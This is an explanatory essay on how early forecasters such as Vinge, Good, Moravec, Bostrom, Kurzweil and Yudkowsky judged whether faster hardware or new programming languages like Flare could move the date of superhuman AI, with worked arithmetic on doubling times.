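# Can progress in hardware and software delay or hasten the Singularity? How early AI forecasters judged the question

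## What does it mean to say that a chip or a programming language moves the date of the Singularity?

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "the technological Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought people could no longer predict the future by extending present trends. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, a small circle of researchers, writers and hobbyists tried to say when it would happen, and they often tied the date to news from the computer industry. A new chip or supercomputer seemed to bring it nearer, while bad software or a poor design that the whole industry had settled on seemed to delay it. To judge such claims, one has to know what event the date refers to and what would count as moving the date.

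### Vinge's event and Good's machine

*Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, from January 1983, as Vinge's first attempt at the subject in print. His fuller statement came ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, which named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years mainly because of the hardware trend. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or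 after 2030. He gave the years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" sets no fixed date for checking it.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, set out the core of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely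 than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He also wanted it soon, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on its early construction.

The word "Singularity" is also used more loosely for accelerating technical progress, which has caused much confusion. Vinge quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memory of a conversation with John von Neumann, in which ever-accelerating technical progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential, and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who popularized the word, starts from accelerating progress. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his "law of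 accelerating returns" as an exponential trend that, he claims, proves the Singularity inevitable and near.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young self-taught AI theorist, tried to distinguish the two senses in a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which he reposted to a mailing list in *What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). By his account, "singularity" first described a mathematical function that goes to infinity, then the center of a black hole, then a breakdown in the ability to understand the future. After Vinge borrowed the word for this last meaning, other people started drawing graphs. The best-known graph matched the growth of computing power to an estimate of what a human brain uses, and gave a date of 2035. Another projected that world population, which fits a hyperbola better than an exponential, would reach infinity in 2029. The population curve has nothing to do with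 machine intelligence, but people conflated the two because the curve was a futuristic graph that went to infinity.

Yudkowsky admitted to adding an infinity of his own, half seriously. If computing speed doubles every two years and computers do the research, then after one doubling the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), when the speed becomes infinite on paper. The series describes what might happen once machine researchers exist and can't be used to predict when that will be.

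Whether a chip or a programming language moves the date depends on what "Singularity" means. If it means the steep part of a curve of progress, every new chip is automatically a point on that curve. In Vinge's sense, a chip is at most a means to the Singularity, and whether it helps is an open question. Yudkowsky later wrote that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

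### The forecasters and their mailing lists

Besides Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, four people recur in the argument over dates. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of the human brain and when machines would match it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* cites his book *Mind Children* (1988) for both the hardware trend and that estimate, so Vinge's date depends heavily on Moravec's work. Robin Hanson, an economist, kept asking the others for an argument that faster or smarter machines would produce the burst of growth they predicted. Hal Finney, a programmer, often took up Hanson's objections and looked for a version of the claim that could withstand them. Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the Singularity himself. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he laid out the technologies, money and organization he thought this would take, and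 that July he helped found the Singularity Institute. He has since disowned what he wrote in 2001 and earlier, so the *Plan* is evidence of how an early forecaster reasoned, not of what he believes now.

Much of the debate took place on email lists. The Extropians list, which began in the early 1990s, was for people who expected technology to lift the usual limits on human life and intelligence. Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, in 2001. It is named after the top level of his "future shock" scale, which rates how advanced a technology a person can comfortably contemplate.

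In September 1998 Hanson tried to get the Extropians to debate one definite claim, Vinge's, and invited Vinge to reply. The debate went badly (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues for another few years, and its existence would make further progress harder to understand than any past advance. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were no part of the concept.

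Hanson meant this as a criticism, but it is useful to separate when the first superhuman intelligence arrives from how quickly the world changes afterwards. Vinge himself allowed for both a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". Philosophers who attack the idea of the Singularity today often dispute the speed of change. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems will soon be many times more intelligent than an ordinary person. A new chip could bring forward the arrival of superhuman intelligence by years without making that claim any more likely to be true.

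### Waiting for hardware, waiting for software

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, a trend now called Moore's law. Forecasters mostly used the name loosely, for growth in computing speed or in computing power per dollar, and they were not careful about the interval either. In an essay that Hanson quoted to the list in 1998, Yudkowsky wrote that computer performance doubles "every couple of years"; in his reply the same day, he referred to an eighteen-month doubling time. Over thirty years, the first figure gives fifteen doublings, a factor of about 33,000, and the second gives twenty, a factor of about a million. Computers get faster, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the same essay, because researchers and technicians find ways to make them faster, so Moore's law is not a law of nature.

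More computing power brings AI closer only if a lack of computing power is holding it back. The date is hardware-limited if researchers already know how to write the necessary program, or would work it out soon after they had a big enough machine to experiment on. In that case, AI arrives when someone can afford the computer. The date is software-limited if computers are already big enough but nobody knows what to run on them.

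Many early forecasts assumed that the date depended largely on hardware, and usually added some years for software. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute a common argument to Moravec, Vinge and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In this argument, computing power beyond that of a human brain will become cheap within a few decades, and programmers will then probably need no more than two decades to produce AI with broadly human-level abilities, so such AI will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's looser summary of the same argument, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), allows thirty years for the software after human-level processors become cheap, for example in 2040. The hardware step extends a trend that anyone can look up, but the software allowance is a guess with no comparable trend to support it, and changing it from twenty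 years to thirty moves the forecast by a decade.

Forecasters disagreed about how much depended on hardware and how much on software. Vinge thought it foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine before hardware matched the brain. He also expected many false starts in the programming, so he thought the machine would probably come only after hardware had gone well past the brain. When he ranked the possible outcomes in the 1998 exchange with Finney and colleagues, his second was that there would be no Singularity because people "never figure out how to get beyond software engineering".

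In the same exchange, Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite position from the hardware forecasters. He claimed that with computing power equal to a brain's and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a transhuman intelligence within five years. With substantially less computing power, he would need about ten years and a good part of the existing Internet. By his account, humanity already had enough hardware and had "passed the point of no return in 1996". The claim was extravagant, but it shows that the two labels are a matter of degree, since even on Yudkowsky's figures better hardware would save about five years.

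His confidence rested on an idea called seed AI. A seed AI starts out less able than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the ability it gains each time, until it passes the human level. Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described it as AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Unlike the machine that begins Good's explosion, a seed AI doesn't have to surpass people at the start, so its programmers have to write only part of the final mind. But they have to write that part in a form the program can understand and revise.

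The *Plan* proposed a new programming language, Flare. Yudkowsky recorded that in April 1999 he thought he saw a direct path from Flare to a self-optimizing compiler, and from there to the Singularity. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run.) Without some such path, a better language could affect the date only by saving programmers time.

### Moving the date, or changing one's mind about it

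"Pushed back" can mean moved later, as when an organizer pushes back a meeting, or moved earlier, as when an archaeologist pushes back the date of the first pottery. "Delay" and "bring forward" avoid this ambiguity.

It is harder to distinguish a change in the date of the Singularity from a change in the forecast. Suppose a laboratory has a program that would be superhuman if it ran on a machine the laboratory cannot yet afford. The price of computing halves every two years, and at that rate the laboratory will be able to buy the machine in 2034. Then a manufacturer unexpectedly discovers a process that immediately cuts the price to a quarter, after which the price keeps falling at the old rate. The cut is equal to two halvings, so the laboratory buys the machine in 2030, and the Singularity comes four years earlier than it otherwise would have. This is a causal shift, and it would have happened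 even if nobody had published a forecast.

Suppose a forecaster has predicted the Singularity for 2040. She reads that a company has delivered a supercomputer she had not expected for another five years, and she changes her date to 2035. But the company had only kept to a schedule it drew up long before, and she had misjudged how far along it was. She revised her estimate because she was better informed, and the delivery did not change when the Singularity would happen.

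The date of the Singularity and forecasts of that date can move independently. If a programmer made a decisive discovery and told nobody, the Singularity would come sooner, but published forecasts would not change. A single piece of news may also involve both, and the forecaster then has to work out how much of the change in her date reflects real acceleration and how much corrects an earlier mistake. A claim that something hastened or delayed the Singularity requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A forecaster who assumes that Moore's law will continue has already counted the next doubling, so a chip that arrives on schedule gives her no reason to move her date. Yudkowsky's "CRNS time" (Current Rate No Singularity), his date for a technology if progress continues at its present pace, was an attempt to set such a baseline.

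Some published dates are targets rather than forecasts. When Yudkowsky announced the *Plan* to the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, he gave 2010 as the target date. The *Plan* explicitly treats 2010 as a probable deadline rather than the most likely year. AI had to be built by then to precede more destructive technologies, chiefly weapons made with nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules. A planner can change a target like this without changing their belief about when AI will come.

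An advance in hardware or software may cause the Singularity to come sooner, by supplying something that AI developers lacked. It may cause a delay, for instance by drawing money and talent into work that does not lead to AI, or by committing the industry to a design that suits AI badly. Or it may have no effect on the date, because the developers are waiting for something else.

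## How much earlier would faster processors bring superhuman AI?

A faster processor helps most if computing power is the only thing that AI developers lack. Moravec, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom based their forecasts on roughly that assumption. Each estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a human brain, then extended the trend in computing power until it reached that number. The same method gives the number of years a faster processor would save, though they mostly worked this out in asides.

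### From the retina to the whole brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because programmers had already reproduced what it does. He saw little use in counting the signals that pass between neurons, since two structures can do the same useful work with very different numbers of signals. He scaled up from the retina to the whole brain in four steps.

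1. The retina's output leaves through about a million nerve fibers, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such million-point images per second, which makes ten million detections.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one comparable detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
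4. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The fourth step is the weakest because it assumes that a cubic centimeter of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimeter of retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec himself called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

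Moravec tried to check his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so at chess the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case their close match supports the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Moravec's estimate from the retina had been ten times as high, he could have found one three-hundredth plausible too.

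The estimate had already risen. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second. For *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. This last change raised the requirement tenfold, but his date stayed near 2030 because he had also learned from new data that the cost of computing was falling faster than he had thought, which roughly offset the increase.

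### From operations per second to a year

A forecast date also depends on how much people will pay for the computer. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match it. He didn't expect AI to arrive with them, because he thought nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He expected it to arrive when a machine "brain" cost about $1,000. In *Mind Children* he had predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the human level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

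The date also depends on the doubling time. Moravec wrote that computer capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and apparently every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 1998, an individual AI program could use about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would end in about 2016 if capacity doubled every 12 months, 2024 if every 18 months and 2033 if every two years. Moravec expected suitable hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s.

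*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower bound. For an upper bound, Bostrom supposed that a computer would have to simulate each neuron separately. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), by 100 signals a second and by 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower bound and sixteen short of the upper. Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom estimated that computers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024, mostly a year or two later than those doubling times imply. He allowed up to another decade before AI researchers could use such machines.

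In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. His curve is steeper than Bostrom's because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. He also assumed that future computers would mostly do the kind of calculation that neural networks use, at a hundredth of the usual cost or less. Kurzweil estimated that this factor of 100 was worth about six years, so without it his 2023 date would be up to six years later.

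Vinge relied on the same trend but was more explicit about how it might fail. He described a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the hardware might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

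If processor speed doubles every 18 months, a thousandfold gap takes 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes 50. Even the larger gap, which the pessimists estimated, would have closed by about 2042 if the trend had lasted. Vinge worried that it would not, because engineers might fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Performance would then level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful hardware but no Singularity.

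### The arithmetic of a faster chip

Let C be the computing power that a laboratory can afford today, R the power it needs, and d the number of years in which affordable computing power doubles. After t years the laboratory can afford C × 2^(t/d). It reaches R after d × log₂(R/C) years, where log₂(R/C) is the number of doublings needed to get from C to R.

Suppose that a manufacturer unexpectedly multiplies computing power by k, and that the trend then continues at its old rate from the higher level. The laboratory now waits only d × log₂(R/kC) years. Subtracting the second wait from the first gives the time saved:

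**years brought forward = d × log₂(k)**

A tenfold gain equals about 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of 18 months it saves about five years. The table gives the result for other gains and doubling times.

| One-off gain above the trend (k) | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years |
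| 100 times | 6.6 years | 10 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |

The gain k measures only improvement beyond the trend. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a chip twice as fast as its predecessor that comes out 18 months later has a k of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the chip saves no time.

Whether a machine is ahead of the trend depends on the doubling time the forecaster assumes. In October 1998 Bostrom added a postscript about a supercomputer that the US Department of Energy had ordered from IBM, due in 2000 and designed to perform 10 trillion operations per second. He judged this to be on Moore's law or perhaps slightly ahead of it. Starting from 1.5 trillion in December 1997, a 12-month doubling time reaches 10 trillion in the second half of 2000, so the machine was on schedule. An 18-month doubling time reaches it only in early 2002. A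 forecaster who used the slower rate could have claimed that the order brought superhuman AI forward by a year or more, provided that AI researchers also benefited from the faster hardware.

Extra money works like a one-off gain. When a commenter asked Moravec why nobody bought a supercomputer for AI, he answered that computing power grows only linearly with money but exponentially with time. He was content to work patiently towards AI around 2020 rather than campaign for a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner. At the 12-month doubling time he then saw, the formula implies that a government spending ten times as much on computers would gain about three years.

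A manufacturing method that lets the whole industry improve faster for decades would save more time than one exceptionally fast processor. Moravec's figures for 1998 leave between 17 and 18 doublings to go. If each doubling took 12 months instead of 18, that would save almost nine years. A single chip would have to beat the trend by a factor of nearly sixty to save as much.

The formula also assumes that the gain lasts. It would understate the effect if faster computers helped engineers design the next generation sooner. Kurzweil built this feedback into his model, in which knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to the computing power in use. The formula would overstate the effect if one company reached a design two years before its rivals. Once they caught up, computing power would return to its old growth curve, and the early chip would have brought AI sooner only if AI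 had already been about to arrive.

### How much depends on the brain estimate

The brain's computing requirement, R, cancels out of the formula, so if hardware alone sets the date, a forecaster who badly misjudges R can still be right about how many years a faster chip saves. The date itself does depend on R. Bostrom's upper bound for R is a thousand times Moravec's estimate, a difference of ten doublings, or 15 years at one doubling every 18 months.

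Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg and several other readers questioned Moravec's paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, published in the same journal. Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, while Moravec used a ratio of 100,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure for the brain might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his neuron ratio implies that it is too large by that much.

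He then made a separate estimate based on the connections between groups of cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's number. The reviewer's two estimates therefore differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

Moravec defended using volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of neurons. He granted that relying on the retina might make his estimate too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have required unusually dense computing or ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain could use.

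Kurzweil was untroubled by such disagreements about the brain's computing power, since an estimate that is wrong by orders of magnitude shifts his date by "a relatively small number of years". Bostrom calculated that if his upper bound were ten times too low, the hardware would come three to five years later. This is a fair defense of the forecasts, as long as the exponential trend continues. But it also implies that most chips hardly affect the date, since a processor that beats the trend by a factor of two saves one to two years at best.

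The defense fails if the trend stops. Suppose affordable computing power levels off at a fifth of what AI needs. A tenfold gain would then make AI possible, while a threefold gain would still be too small, and neither effect can be expressed as a number of years.

How seriously to take this depends on how long one expects Moore's law to hold. Bostrom doubted that it had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and his later dates lie past that limit. Moravec was more confident because he remembered the mid-1970s, when experienced engineers wrote many articles explaining why chips were close to their limits, yet progress sped up. Research laboratories already had solutions, and companies paid to develop them once they had to. One such recovery is encouraging, but it can't show that laboratories will always have another solution.

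Even if hardware improves steadily, there is no exact point at which it becomes powerful enough for human-level AI. A laboratory with too little computing power might still run a human-level program slowly, though Vinge thought this far-fetched.

Faster chips would also still matter after the first human-level AI. Bostrom observed that such a system would think twice as fast after the next doubling of processor speed, and much faster than any person after a few more, even if nobody improved its program. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the important kind of superhumanity. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching any human insight.

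### Where the program would come from

Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational-intelligence researcher, objected in the peer commentary that knowing how much computing power matches the brain doesn't tell a programmer what software to run. He recalled that the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese effort to build computers for AI, had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and "not much came out of it". The hardware forecasters agreed in principle. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and Bostrom concedes in a later essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, that the time needed for the software is harder to analyze rigorously.

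Bostrom's own dates show that the formula gives the most time a faster chip can save when hardware and software develop independently. He made what he called a wild guess that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to imitate them. If the hardware arrived between 2004 and 2008, it would be ready before the software, and a faster chip would save nothing. If the hardware arrived in 2024, a tenfold gain at the 18-month doubling time would save the full five years. If it arrived in 2015, at the 12-month doubling time, the same gain would get the hardware ready a few months before the software, so it would save only three years.

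Moravec argued, mainly from the history of AI, that cheap computing power leads people to develop the software to use it. The computing power that money could buy grew about a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but he calculated that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. Budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers bought cheaper machines rather than faster ones. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and within a decade computers were reading text and recognizing speech, and robots were driving across the country. On this account, the chips of the 1970s and 1980s did little for AI because AI researchers did not get the added power. Forecasters should therefore track the computers that AI researchers use, not the fastest machines in weapons laboratories.

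Moravec also described how software changes as computers get faster. At 1 MIPS, a programmer had to craft every step of a program by hand to make a robot follow a white line. At 100 MIPS, a program could follow a road by testing many hypotheses against its input. It had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than an overworked programmer could.

Programs that read printed text developed the same way. At around 10 MIPS they used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS they learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples. If this pattern holds generally, extra computing power replaces some of the programmer's work, so faster chips lead to earlier software as well as earlier hardware.

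The evidence is good for vision, speech and chess, but much weaker for common sense and general reasoning. Hanson objected that Moravec had taken his examples from fields that researchers already knew lacked computing power. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of computing power and knowledge. He also argued that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures. Engineers had already repeated much of that work, so he thought they could finish it with a feasible amount of trial and error.

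Moravec, however, allowed time for trial and error. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec 1991) lays out four generations of robots, one per decade, from simple machines after 2000 to robots that reason like people in the 2030s. His later essay *Rise of the Robots* gives 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellectual abilities, about ten years after his date for the hardware. If those ten years are a fixed delay that begins when the hardware is cheap, a faster chip brings the whole schedule forward by d × log₂(k). But if each generation has to spend years in homes and factories before engineers can design the next, a faster chip shortens only the wait for hardware between generations.

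Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress depends on the computing power each researcher has, one shouldn't dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to one site in a hundred would have provided "about a seven year advantage", which is what the formula gives for k = 100 and a doubling time of one year. In a small model he then built, a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and need 100 million MIPS each. The cost of computing halves every year, so they succeed in year 20. If half of them were fired and the others had twice the computing power, AI could arrive in year 19. With an eighth of the staff and eight times the power each, it could arrive in year 17, and with ten people, each using a $10 million supercomputer, in year 14.

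Moravec didn't believe the last result. He wrote that many discoveries depend on luck and that ten people can't make enough attempts. He still maintained that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under 1998 conditions, but accepted that other shortages would limit progress if someone gave a few researchers an enormous machine overnight. Hanson replied that the model needed a rule for how the number of successful experiments depends on both researchers and machines. He pointed out that without some penalty for having too many workers, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once hardware became cheap enough.

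## Could a better programming language bring superhuman AI sooner?

Moravec expected cheap computing to lead to the software for AI. Some programmers on the Extropians and SL4 lists suspected that their own tools were slowing the work, in which case a better programming language could bring AI sooner even if computers stayed the same. The most ambitious proposal for such a language was Flare, which Yudkowsky sketched in the *Plan* and the Singularity Institute launched as a project in July 2001.

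Early programmers wrote the numeric codes that a processor executes. Later languages let programmers write named procedures, and then "objects", which bundle data with the procedures that act on it. In an overview for programmers, the Singularity Institute (2001) argued that each step brought programming closer to the way people think. People also note facts about things and use them later to make decisions in other contexts, so the institute proposed an "annotative" language, in which a program could attach a note to anything. It expected annotative programming to be the successor to object-oriented programming, and admitted that this was "a big claim".

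### Annotative programming

Flare would store data as XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with a named tag and allows tags inside other tags. The institute's example was a person called Bob. In simplified form, Flare might store him like this:

```
<human>
  <name>Bob</name>
  <hands>2</hands>
  <legs>2</legs>
</human>
```

Suppose another programmer later writes a module called "society", which keeps track of social status. She would write `person%.status = 19`, where `person` refers to Bob, and the stored object would become:

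```
<human>
  <name>Bob</name>
  <hands>2</hands>
  <legs>2</legs>
  <p-society>
    <status>19</status>
  </p-society>
</human>
```

Whoever first defined Bob did not have to foresee that anyone would add a note recording his status, and older code still reads two hands and two legs. The `p-society` tag keeps the note from overwriting a "status" that another module has defined. Programmers can attach notes to any part of the object, including the number of hands or another note.

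Python already let programmers add a property to an object like Bob. But they could not attach a further note to that property if it was a plain number, and other code that inspected Bob might treat the new property as part of his original definition. Lisp, a language from the 1950s with a long history in AI research, stores programs and data as lists. An item's position in a list often determines its meaning, so inserting an item can change the meaning of the others.

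Flare programs would be XML too. Programmers would type in FlareSpeak, a notation much like Python, and the computer would store the code as a tree of tags. A function would be a branch of that tree and could carry notes, as Bob does. Ideally the program's state, meaning the current values of its variables and the point it has reached, would also be XML, so one program could watch another run step by step. The institute doubted that even its own work needed this last feature.

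The benefit for AI comes from applying notes to code. The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how a simple AI might try to improve a function. A programmer declares that the function must have no side effects, meaning it changes nothing outside itself, and attaches a set of tests. The AI reads the notes, alters the function and runs it. If the new version breaks the declared rule, the interpreter (the program that executes Flare code) reports an error. Otherwise, the AI compares the new version's performance with the old one's. In an ordinary language, the researchers would first have to become specialists in compilers and interpreters to build the tools for such an experiment.

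### From Flare to a seed AI

The *Plan* alternates between improvements to Flare and improvements to Aicore, a general framework for building AI programs. Flare Zero would be a quick version with perhaps half to four-fifths of the intended functions. Aicore One would be written in Python in the meantime and would supply general abilities such as planning and prediction. Yudkowsky hoped it would at least match Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which had discovered useful rules in areas from game-playing to chip design.

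A developer would apply Aicore to a subject by writing a "domdule", or domain module. A domdule for a company's cash flow would contain a way to represent payments and small routines that detect simple facts about them, such as similarities or trends. Aicore would use these facts to reason about the company's finances. Yudkowsky thought the best subject was source code. People have a part of the brain specialized for vision but none for code, so he compared the human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel.

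In the next version, Flare One, the Aicore AI would help programmers edit and debug their work. In Flare Two, Aicore would be part of the language itself, so programmers could leave more of the detail to the computer's common sense. Aicore Two, rewritten in Flare, would come with a worldwide pool where AI programs could share useful rules they had discovered.

After some years of this, the domdules for code would be good enough to make a self-optimizing compiler, an idea Yudkowsky credited to Dan Clemmensen, another writer on the Singularity. The compiler would translate Flare into machine instructions, removing the speed penalty for writing in a slow but expressive language. It would also translate machine instructions back into readable, commented Flare, so the AI could read all the software it ran on, including its own program, and start to optimize itself.

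Aicore Three would learn to connect its domdules, which people had connected by hand in earlier versions. The last step was Elisson, the seed AI. Its programmers would explain every level of the design to it, including the reasons for the design, in a form it could revise.

A compiler that improves itself soon runs out of improvements, even though it looks like the point where Good's intelligence explosion could begin. Suppose it makes any program run three times as fast without changing what the program does. If it compiles itself, it will run in a third of the time, but the code it produces will be no better than before, and compiling itself again will gain nothing. To go further, the system needs new ideas about how to optimize or how to think. Yudkowsky recognized this, expecting the compiler to yield "a superbly optimized design" but not a new design with a new purpose. He thought even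 Aicore Three might still lack the necessary creativity, and he worried that the worldwide pool would make all its easy gains in the first two days.

A one-off gain in speed can still matter if hardware limits when AI arrives. In that case, a compiler that makes AI programs run ten times as fast brings AI forward by as many years as a chip that is ten times as fast.

### Whether Flare could change the date

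Flare Zero was not on the *Plan*'s critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project ends. Yudkowsky wrote that Aicore would not need Flare until about Aicore Two, because programmers could imitate some of its techniques in Python. His estimates, which he called wild guesses, were that Flare would be stable enough for AI work one to two years after he handed it to another programmer, and that Aicore One would be ready for business use after three to four. Flare would then be usable at least a year before Aicore One was finished, so finishing Flare sooner would not have directly brought the seed AI forward. However, he thought a seed AI would need the full language, because it would require a self-optimizing compiler, which would in turn require Flare.

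Yudkowsky nevertheless wanted to put the first money and people into Flare, because it was easier to build than Aicore and much easier to explain. A successful language would give the project experience, contacts and credibility, and would help start an AI industry. By his account, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so companies would have good reason to adopt tools that made software cheaper. They would then pay for further development, and thousands of outside programmers would contribute domdules. In this part of the argument, Flare hastens AI by attracting people and money, which a mediocre but popular language might also do.

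By April 2001, however, a note at the head of the *Plan* described much of this strategy as obsolete. An AI industry might be unnecessary, and the institute now planned for a private team to build the seed AI in three stages. When the institute launched Flare three months later, most of the *Plan*'s indirect reasons for the language no longer applied. The main remaining reasons were that Flare might save the institute's own programmers time and might help an AI read code.

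### Goertzel's formal language

Ben Goertzel proposed a language for a different kind of self-improvement in the SL4 thread *A fairly concrete path to the Singularity*. Patrick McCuller (2001) quoted the proposal, signed "Ben", in his reply of 26 April, and in June, Yudkowsky (2001) credited Goertzel with starting an SL4 thread on the same material. Goertzel (2001) recounted in *Webmind* that he and his colleagues at Webmind Inc. had spent 1997 to 2000 turning a theory of mind into a detailed software design and writing much of the code.

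Goertzel asked first for a database of formal knowledge about algorithms, programming languages and AI. It would be modeled on Mizar, a project that writes mathematical theorems and proofs in a form a computer can check. He thought a young AI would absorb such material more easily than journal articles, because articles depend on unstated human assumptions.

Goertzel also wanted an efficient language with "a purely formal semantics", an exact mathematical definition of what every statement does. An AI could use this definition to work out what a change to its program would do before making it. C and C++ were poor candidates because they use pointers, variables that hold memory addresses. One part of a program can use a pointer to change data almost anywhere in memory, so the AI may need a formal model of the memory to prove something about even a single function. Java avoided this problem,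 but he thought it was still too slow for a large AI. Microsoft's new language C# might be suitable, and his fellow AI developer Peter Voss was evaluating it.

McCuller, who defended Java, thought Goertzel had used it for a demanding application before it was ready, and on cheap hardware. He argued that IBM and Compaq had tens of billions of dollars at stake in making Java fast, and that better computers were for sale. Staying with Java would also let Goertzel keep years of existing code, whereas C# would take a couple of years to mature and would give him the same trouble as early Java. This is a good objection to any claim that a new language will hasten AI, because the language has to save more time than programmers spend waiting for it, learning it and rewriting what they already have.

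McCuller liked the database but pointed out that Mizar's developers had worked for 28 years, had about 20,000 theorems and still had more to do. Mizar's notation was also too limited for computer science. If an AI needed a comparable library about programming, writing it could take far longer than designing the language.

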